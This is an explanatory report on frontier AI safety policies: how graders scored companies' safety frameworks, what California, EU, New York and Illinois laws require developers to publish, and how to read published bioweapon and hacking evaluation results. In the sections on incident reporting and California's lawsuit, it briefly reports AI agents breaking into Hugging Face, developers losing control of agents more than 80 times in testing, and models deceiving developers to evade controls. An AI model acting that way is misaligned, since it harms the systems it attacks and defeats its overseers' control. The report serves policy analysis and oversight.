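A framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on a criterion. A score of 0% means the framework never mentions the subject, 50% means a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means exemplary treatment. Firm promises score higher than statements about what a company "may" do.

Anthropic's 26% for risk identification, for example, is a weighted average of three scores. The company got 37.5% for covering known risks, 0% for looking for unknown ones, and 28.5% for modelling how risks turn into harm. These scores have weights of 40%, 20% and 40%, so they contribute 15, 0 and 11.4 points.

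| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
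| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy (dated 14 May 2025 in Anthropic's changelog), version 2 of OpenAI's framework, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's and the August 2025 version of xAI's. Anthropic's 34% is therefore for a policy that still contained its pledge to pause. Stelling and colleagues did not grade the version that replaced it.

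### The peer ceiling

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion. Suppose there were only two criteria with equal weight. Company A scores 75 and 0, and company B scores 0 and 50. Their averages are 37.5 and 25, but a company that copied A on the first criterion and B on the second would score 62.5.

The ceiling across the real criteria is 54%, three times the median. The study's opening summary gives 51%, apparently by mistake. It lists the ceiling for risk analysis as 28%, which is OpenAI's score on that dimension, but the full results give 39%.

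Stelling and colleagues use the ceiling to argue that companies could do much better without inventing anything new. The argument is strongest for governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so an AI company mostly just needs to copy them. For risk analysis, the best practices combined reach only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to do it well.

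There are two reasons to be cautious about the 54%. It combines the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, so any top score that is too generous raises it. Also, on 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score comes from outside the five companies the authors consider to be at the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). G42, for instance, gets the top score on external audits, 90%, mainly for promising to commission one every year. The authors acknowledge that such a promise may be easier to make for a company under less pressure to carry it out.

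### What the frameworks lack

**Risk tolerance** is the most risk a company will accept. Ideally it includes a probability, such as a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. No company states its tolerance in that form. Meta scores highest on setting a tolerance, with 22%, because it describes the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. xAI gives a figure for misuse, more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but does not say how likely such an event may be. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms.

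If a company's framework doesn't specify how much risk the company will tolerate, nobody can check whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

Nine of the twelve companies score 0% on looking for new kinds of risk before they release a model, and the other three score no more than 10%. OpenAI's first framework included a team for this work, but the graded version did not.

Companies often leave themselves discretion by writing that they "may consider" an important step such as a pause, or will take it "as appropriate". They also tend to promise to develop a safeguard without describing it. Uncertainty about what will work is a fair reason for such wording, but the wording also lets a company do very little and still keep its promise.

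**Independent oversight.** The median score for having an executive in charge of risk is 0%. Anthropic comes closest with its Responsible Scaling Officer. The post dates back to the first version of the company's policy, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Seven companies score 0% on internal audit. Only OpenAI and Naver score well on having a board committee that oversees risk decisions.

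xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were grading them. In February 2025, xAI promised to have outside experts test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency. By August, xAI had dropped the promise of outside testing and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that would review decisions, but version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The company also removed its only example of substantial acceleration, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, from the threshold for automated research.

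Either company may have found its earlier text unworkable, or may have kept the same practices and described them more vaguely. Stelling and colleagues complain mainly that readers cannot tell which happened, because the companies did not explain the changes. They contrast this with the third version of Anthropic's policy, which weakened the policy far more but came with a long public justification.

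Anthropic scores highest on sharing evaluation results, at 77%, ahead of OpenAI and Microsoft, both at 64%. Magic and Naver score 0%. All twelve companies score 0% on a related promise to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

These individual scores are more useful than the total for readers interested in publication. Sharing evaluation results makes up a tenth of the monitoring score, which is half of the risk treatment score, which is a quarter of the total. A company that went from promising nothing about sharing results to promising everything would therefore gain only 1.25 percentage points overall.

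### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades companies as a whole. The July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The domains include safety frameworks, current harms, and risk assessment, which covers the tests companies actually ran on their flagship models.

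The Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, so it included Anthropic's third version. It also surveyed the companies, and five responded. A panel of seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. The panel included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Panel members could weight the indicators within a domain however they liked. The Institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domains.

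The index uses SaferAI's four dimensions to assess safety frameworks. SaferAI shared its evidence, but the panel assigned the grades. The table shows the panel's grades beside the scores from SaferAI's study.

| Company | Framework grade | Overall grade | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | C+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | C− | D+ | 21% |
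| xAI | D | F | 16% |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | Not graded |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | Not graded |
| DeepSeek | F | F | Not graded |
| Mistral | F | F | Not graded |

One passage of the index gives OpenAI an overall C+, but its average of 2.28 falls just below the 2.3 needed for that grade.

The panel found Anthropic's framework the most detailed, but criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for retreating from earlier promises to pause. One member thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks across the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) made this criticism its headline. The grade alone does not show that the company with the best framework also received some of the harshest comments.

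The Future of Life Institute's earlier *AI Safety Index* (2025) covered eight companies. Between the two editions, OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C and xAI's from D to F, while Meta's rose from D to D+. A small change like Meta's may be partly due to changes in the method, because the Institute had added two indicators and a new panel member.

### Why the rankings differ

SaferAI ranks Meta just above Google DeepMind, and the Institute's panel puts them in the opposite order. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, a much wider gap.

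The grades differ mostly because graders count different things. Stelling and colleagues reward explicit promises, and Meta makes more of these than Google DeepMind on modelling threats and watching for new risks after release. Google DeepMind more often qualifies its commitments with "may" and "if deemed necessary". Graders who also count safety research or model cards rate Google DeepMind higher. The Institute's panel used SaferAI's dimensions but had newer evidence and chose its own weights.

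When scores are this close, changing the weights alone can change the order. Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta on risk treatment, 27% to 20%. If that dimension counted for 40% of the total and the other three for 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead Meta overall by 21.8% to 21.0%. First place could also change. If governance were cut to 10% and each of the other dimensions raised to 30%, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 32.9% to 31.3%. No reasonable weights would put Cohere ahead of OpenAI or Anthropic, because the gaps are far too large.

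Scores from different graders are not directly comparable. *AI safety policies*, an earlier rapid review from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, gave Amazon 58%, while SaferAI gave it 18%. The two reviews used different criteria, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that Amazon's promises got worse.

The graders also differ in how they treat companies that have not published a framework. SaferAI left them out, while the Future of Life Institute includes them. The institute's panel gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, partly in credit for their dedicated safety teams. That is only one step below the grade for xAI, which has a framework.

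### What a grade can miss

A company may do more or less than it wrote in its framework. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. Anthropic described an open-ended search for harmful behaviour in a 2022 research paper but didn't mention the practice in its framework, so the company got no credit for it.

Stelling and colleagues accept that their scores may underrate a careful company that writes little down, but they say they chose practices a company ought to document publicly. A detailed promise may expose the company to legal liability, which they regard as part of what makes it accountable. Their scores are therefore more useful for holding a company to its word than for finding out which company is safest, which they agree outsiders cannot do without independent audits.

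The Future of Life Institute reduces the problem by grading tests and incidents as well as promises. But it still depends mainly on what companies disclose and has to assume that their official reports are true.

Another problem is that SaferAI checks whether a process exists without judging its quality. A company could get high marks for thresholds set so high that a dangerous model would pass, or for hiring an auditor who lacks the necessary expertise. OpenAI scores 90% for having a Safety Advisory Group to advise its leaders. The Institute's panel objected that the leaders can override this group. SaferAI noticed this too, but counted it under a separate criterion, on whether anyone can challenge management.

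Stelling and colleagues say that judging quality would require internal documents and data on how well safeguards work. That is true of many safeguards, but a reader can spot some weak thresholds, such as xAI's for biological weapons, from the text alone.

**Scorers' judgment.** Comparing SaferAI's scores with METR's counts shows how differently careful readers can treat the same documents.

| Subject | METR's count | SaferAI's score |
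|---|---|---|
| Eliciting a model's full ability | Missing at Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI | 0% for the same five companies |
| When to run evaluations | Present at OpenAI, Meta and Amazon | 0% for all three |
| Conditions for halting development | Present at Google DeepMind, missing at xAI | 10% for Google DeepMind, 50% for xAI |

SaferAI and METR agree completely on elicitation. SaferAI wants tests at fixed intervals or after a set increase in computing power, while METR's standard for timing is less strict.

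The disagreement about halting is harder to explain. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances, while OpenAI wrote that it would halt. SaferAI gave both companies half marks on halting development. xAI's score is generous, because SaferAI says it marks down discretionary language.

SaferAI seems too harsh on xAI elsewhere. xAI sets a limit of 1 in 20 on answers to restricted questions, which amounts to a required refusal rate. SaferAI gives such a rate as an example of a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, yet states that no company sets one. It gave xAI's limit 0%, when the limit may deserve a low score because it covers only part of the risk, but not zero.

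Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could score some passages differently. One researcher scored three of the dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. This is weaker than having two people score each framework independently, but the team also published more than 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions, so readers can find the specific points where they disagree. The Institute keeps its panel members' individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C means that everyone agreed or that an A and an F were averaged.

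The graders have interests as well. SaferAI helped write the G42 framework, which came third in SaferAI's own study, as the study discloses in a footnote. Campos, Papadatos and Murray co-wrote both the study and the risk management framework that supplied its criteria. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and its chair, Max Tegmark, warned when the latest grades came out that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", Axios reported. These interests are a reason to prefer scores that come with published reasoning, though they don't make the scores wrong.

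**Standards from other industries.** A nuclear regulator can ask for the probability of an accident because engineers have decades of records on how reactors and their parts fail. AI developers have little such data. A company could raise its score by setting a risk tolerance, but it could not show that it was staying within that limit without being able to estimate the risk.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (2024) raised the problem of measurement validity, which is whether a number measures what it is supposed to. Stelling and colleagues cite her work on it. Just as a biology score may be a poor measure of a model's danger, a framework's score may be a poor measure of how well the company manages risk.

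Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational and say low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also argue that AI companies may need to plan further ahead than airlines or nuclear operators did. Those industries improved safety after accidents, but some AI harms could be irreversible, dangerous abilities may appear suddenly, and a model might hide what it can do. Stating a risk tolerance is useful even before anyone can measure the risk accurately, because outsiders can see if the company later loosens it.

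How much the low scores matter depends on what a framework is for. Flexible wording may be sensible if a company writes its framework mainly to develop its own practices, because firm rules written too early can turn out to be wrong. But regulators and the public need promises specific enough to check if they are to hold the company to account. Stelling and colleagues leave open which purpose frameworks should serve, but find that the current ones are better suited to the company's own learning. Lawmakers, however, have begun to rely on them for accountability.

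## What developers are required to publish

California and the European Union already require the largest AI developers to have a safety framework and to report on their tests for severe risks. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect later. Under each law, developers publish some of this information and send some only to a government office, so they can comply fully while the public sees little more than a summary.

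| Regime | Developers covered | Framework | Evaluation results | Redactions | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Public | Public: a summary with each new model. State only: summaries on internal use | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other legal duties | Up to $1 million per violation |
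| EU Code of Practice, enforceable from August 2026 | Models of at least 10^25 operations offered in the EU | AI Office: full text. Public: a summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk | AI Office: full model report. Public: a summary, on the same condition | Public summaries can omit what would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive business information | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
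| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Public, in more detail than in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315, main duties from January 2028 | Same two tests as California | Public | Public: a summary with each new model, and a summary of a yearly audit. State only: the full audit | Audit summaries appear in redacted form | Civil cases, which only the state's attorney general can bring |

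### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. He had vetoed a stronger bill also written by State Senator Scott Wiener. That bill originally included third-party audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Wiener predicted that an audit requirement could return under the next governor.

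The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Only "large" developers have to publish a framework or test results. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Other developers have to publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. A start-up with billions in investment but little revenue could therefore release one of the world's most capable models without publishing any dangerous-capability results.

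The Act concerns "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
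- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The second item doesn't cover a model that helps a human hacker who stays in charge, although the cyber thresholds of OpenAI and other companies are partly about that kind of help. The definition is stricter on weapons. It excludes information that people can get in similar form elsewhere, but not if the only other sources are foundation models. A developer can't dismiss its model's help with a weapon by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same help, although Amazon's threshold might allow this.

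A large developer must publish a framework on its website that describes its approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks from its own use of its models. The Act lets the developer choose its thresholds. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new text and the reasons for the change. xAI and Google DeepMind removed promises from their frameworks in 2025 without explaining why. The Act would now require a large developer to publish its reasons for a material change like that.

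The developer must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card, by the time it releases each new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else the developer did to follow its framework. Before the Act took effect, xAI launched Grok 4 without such a report, which a large developer can no longer lawfully do with a frontier model.

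The Act's duty to summarise results does not clearly extend to scores. The developer of the model that broke into 9 of 40 practice networks could argue that "we tested its hacking ability and it is below our threshold" is a summary. The Act does not explicitly require the developer to add that it allowed only one attempt per network, or to release the logs. It encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice in these reports, but does not require them to.

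Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

### What only California's government sees

A developer must publish the transparency report when it makes a model available to outsiders. No report is required for a model that only the company's staff use, however capable it is. For these models, a large developer must send summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office must restrict access to officials with a specific need to know.

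Reports of "critical safety incidents" are also exempt. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, the Office must produce a yearly report that anonymises and combines the details of these incidents.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without physically hurting anyone, so the attack would probably be reportable only as this kind of deception, and lawyers could argue either way about whether it qualifies.

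### How a promise becomes binding

SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if a developer doesn't comply, fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold and far less for the leading developers, so a lawsuit may worry developers more than the fine.

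Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and describes its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as voluntary. Breaking a promise that appears only in the RSP therefore probably wouldn't breach its statutory framework. Anthropic could still be liable for misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, because the ban on doing so applies to any statement except those made reasonably and in good faith.

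### The European Union's Code of Practice

In Europe the legal duties come from the AI Act, and the Code of Practice explains how a developer can meet them. The safety duties start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for staff at AI companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code's safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. It can also expect more requests for information.

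A signatory to the Code gives the AI Office its framework and, for each new model, a Safety and Security Model Report. Measure 10.2 requires the signatory to publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it need not publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. A public summary of a model report contains a high-level description of the results and safeguards. California's publication rule is stricter because developers must publish a summary with every new frontier model, whether or not it is judged necessary.

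The Code has stricter testing requirements than SB 53 and covers harmful manipulation, which SB 53 leaves out. Evaluators should have enough computing power, staff and time and, where appropriate, a version of the model with minimal safeguards. The Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days. Developers should also bring in independent outside evaluators unless the new model is similarly safe or safer. These rules address weak elicitation, but it is mainly the AI Office that can see whether a developer followed them.

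Incident reporting is also broader. Kodama and Chen give a deadline of five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for reporting serious disruption to critical infrastructure, whether or not anyone is injured.

Signatories were expected to follow the Code from August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules a year later. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine under the AI Act would be 3% of that turnover, or $600 million.

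### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is mostly similar to SB 53. According to Kodama and Chen, the two main differences are that RAISE gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident and requires them to write more detailed frameworks.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that auditors will check whether large developers comply with their own frameworks. The developer publishes a redacted summary, and the full report goes to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The audits and the duties to publish a framework and transparency reports begin in 2028. A ban on misrepresenting catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework starts in 2027.

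An audit of this kind should reveal if a company promised to test every model and skipped one, but it won't necessarily reveal that the promised test was too easy, because a company that runs an easy test as promised is complying with its framework.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus around published frameworks and also cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

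### Do binding frameworks reward vague promises?

California's SB 53 makes a developer's framework binding, which gives the developer a reason to promise less. One developer might write that outside experts will test every new model for two weeks, while a rival writes that it "may seek external input where appropriate". If both skip outside testing, California can fine only the first. Stelling and colleagues found plenty of this discretionary wording before the law took effect.

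Vagueness also has drawbacks for developers under these laws. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to all ten subjects, so it can't stay silent on an awkward one. If it later replaces "will" with "may" on an important point, it has to publish the change and justify it. Journalists, graders and legislators can then compare the weaker wording with what rivals wrote.

How well this works depends on how strictly California interprets the duty to "describe" an approach. A framework that promises only "appropriate" thresholds arguably describes nothing, and the attorney general could treat it as non-compliant. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the Act. New York answers the objection more directly by requiring more detail.

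Legislators could also write the tests and thresholds into law, which would leave companies less room for vagueness. Anthropic argued against this in 2025 because evaluation methods become outdated within months. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Ziosi describes an approach in which companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, government bodies verify it, and later laws can build on what they learn. On that view, a vague framework is disappointing but still useful, because it shows legislators where they need to be more specific. The objection remains strong against relying on fines for broken promises, since those fall on the companies that promised most.

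### Anthropic's two proposals

Anthropic has twice proposed such a law, which would apply to Anthropic itself. Its July 2025 version, the *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, came before SB 53 and resembles it. The proposal would require large developers to publish a secure development framework, certify publicly that they comply with it, and publish a system card with each new model or substantial new capability. Developers could redact trade secrets, other confidential business information and details that would endanger the public or the model's security, but they would have to identify each redaction and briefly justify it.

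Anthropic suggested limiting the rules to companies with revenue of around $100 million, or with around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The spending test would cover well-funded start-ups that SB 53 largely exempts. One of Anthropic's main reasons for wanting a law was that companies could otherwise stop their voluntary disclosures as models became more powerful.

The 2025 proposal's enforcement provisions were mild. The attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, but a developer would have 30 days to fix them. SB 53 has no such grace period. It also explicitly covers autonomous cyberattacks, while the 2025 proposal covered only weapons and harmful autonomy.

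By June 2026 Anthropic considered transparency alone insufficient. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposed that developers test their models for four risks (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research) and publish a summary of the results. Developers would still publish a framework and system cards, along with a new risk report at least every six months. The rules would cover companies that develop models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

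The most demanding requirement is that a reader of the public risk report should be able to follow most of the developer's reasoning and reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to that of someone with all the developer's information. A report that gave only a conclusion would not meet this standard, and one that gave scores without an explanation probably wouldn't either. The reports would also have to cover models that a company uses only internally, if these are substantially riskier than the ones it sells. In California, that information goes to a state office and is kept confidential.

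An outside evaluator would read the unredacted report, question the developer, and publish its opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagrees with the conclusions. Fines would grow with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue. Anthropic also set out ways for governments to block dangerous models, including one that would require an agency to go to court first.

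The 2026 proposal would require system cards in fewer cases than SB 53 does. A developer would have to publish a card only when it released a model for general access that was materially more capable than its earlier models in one of the four risk areas, or that had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable one. A release limited to selected customers would not require a card, whereas SB 53 generally counts any release to outsiders unless it is for development or testing.

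Anthropic would benefit commercially from the proposal in one respect, because it already publishes risk reports at least every six months and its rivals would have to start doing so. That benefit doesn't determine whether the rules are good, and the fines would apply to Anthropic too.

### The position at the end of 2026

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was investigating OpenAI by August 2026 and subpoenaed the company in September. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), his department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

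On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by assuring it of monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its internal policies. He also alleges that the company told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information on all the incidents.

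No court has ruled on these claims. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. If Bonta wins on the deception claim, a company's public assurances about safety could cost it far more than SB 53's fines.

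The other threat to state law comes from the federal government. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law overrides it, but Congress has passed no such law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House later proposed a national standard, and the Federal Trade Commission issued a draft policy statement. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute.

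Federal pressure has still had an effect. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. According to Broadband Breakfast, Section 9(b) would stop states from adding significant duties for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Those subjects are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Supporters of a single standard argue that differing state rules are costly. Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind the Utah bill, said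 of a proposal to suspend state rules for three years that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan now wants the bill to set a federal minimum that overrides only weaker state laws. According to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. She had not released the full text by late November, and it was unclear who would decide whether a state rule, such as Illinois's yearly audit, is stronger than the federal one.

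## What published evaluation reports show

California only requires developers to publish a summary of their test results, but some companies publish far more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, has more than 200 pages. About 45 of them cover catastrophic risks and hacking. Even with that much detail, it can be hard to tell why a score led to a particular verdict.

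### How to read a result

Six details determine how much a reader can conclude from a published score:

- **The threshold:** which dangerous ability the developer was looking for.
- **The test:** how many questions or tasks it had, in what format, and who graded the answers.
- **The model version:** whether the developer tested the finished model or an earlier one, and which safeguards were on.
- **The elicitation:** what tools the model had and how many attempts it got.
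- **The comparison:** how human experts did on the same test or, failing that, how earlier models did.
- **The argument:** why this score led to this verdict, and what score would have led to a different one.

### A biological result: Claude Mythos 5.1

In its system cards, Anthropic calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. One of its tests for CB-1 is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of multiple-choice questions, some with images, about practical problems in virology. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221.

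Anthropic treats any VCT score at or above the expert average as notable. For two longer tasks, in which a model plans how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish, Anthropic set the threshold at 0.80, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. The model did worse at designing DNA fragments that would get past screening by companies that make DNA to order, meeting all five criteria for only 1 of 10 pathogens. Anthropic doubts that this test shows whether the fragments would work biologically and plans to drop the test.

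Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 may cross CB-1 and gave it the protections meant for a model that does. This decision is easy to accept because it is cautious. If the model is less capable than its test results suggest, the main harm is that some legitimate biologists face unnecessary safeguards.

Anthropic gives conflicting accounts of which model version it tested. It first states that it ran all these evaluations on the final version of Mythos 5.1, but two pages later it says that several scores come from an earlier version without safeguards, because refusals would have lowered them. The second account is more specific and probably correct. The version without safeguards still refused occasionally.

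Small differences between VCT scores also mean little. Anthropic had recently updated its VCT software, which moved Claude Opus 5 from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these changes meaningful. By the same standard, the 0.01 by which Mythos 5.1 trails Mythos 5 isn't meaningful either.

Anthropic also decided that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but its argument for this is harder to check. It asked experts to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert.

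One exercise suggests the opposite. Five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The biologist was a plant pathologist on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. The pathologist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably distinguish the two kinds of team, and the best microbiologist team beat one of the pathologist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the microbiologists largely made up for their lack of specialist expertise.

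A model that lets generalists match specialists is moving towards what CB-2 describes. But the exercise was small, and the specialists were not the few world-leading weapons experts the threshold concerns. Anthropic gave more weight to the model's failures. The model made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, guessed at doses and rarely had new ideas. Anthropic says some of these faults may be worse in the version without safeguards that its testers used, so part of the case that the model falls short of CB-2 may not apply to the finished model.

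Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. In the summary of the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic relies mostly on the comparison that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. This is reasonable for a single release, but modest differences add up over many releases, and no single one may seem large enough to change the verdict.

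This became a practical problem in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's results from a later exercise of the same kind. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without Mythos 5.2. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model remained below CB-2 but asked what higher number would have put it above that threshold.

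### A cyber result: GPT-6 Astra

The best-known score behind GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity is its 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the score among the model's achievements.

Astra's score is much lower on newer material. noze's launch article, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 39.0% for Astra on a set from June to August 2026, compared with 11.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the older material was contaminated, as OpenAI suspected, 39.0% is a better guide to what Astra can do with a flaw it has never seen, although the newer flaws may also be harder.

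OpenAI's verdict could still be right despite the drop, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works, and a model that can exploit 39% of recent ones is dangerous. However, both percentages leave it unclear whether Astra can attack enough different systems to meet the threshold.

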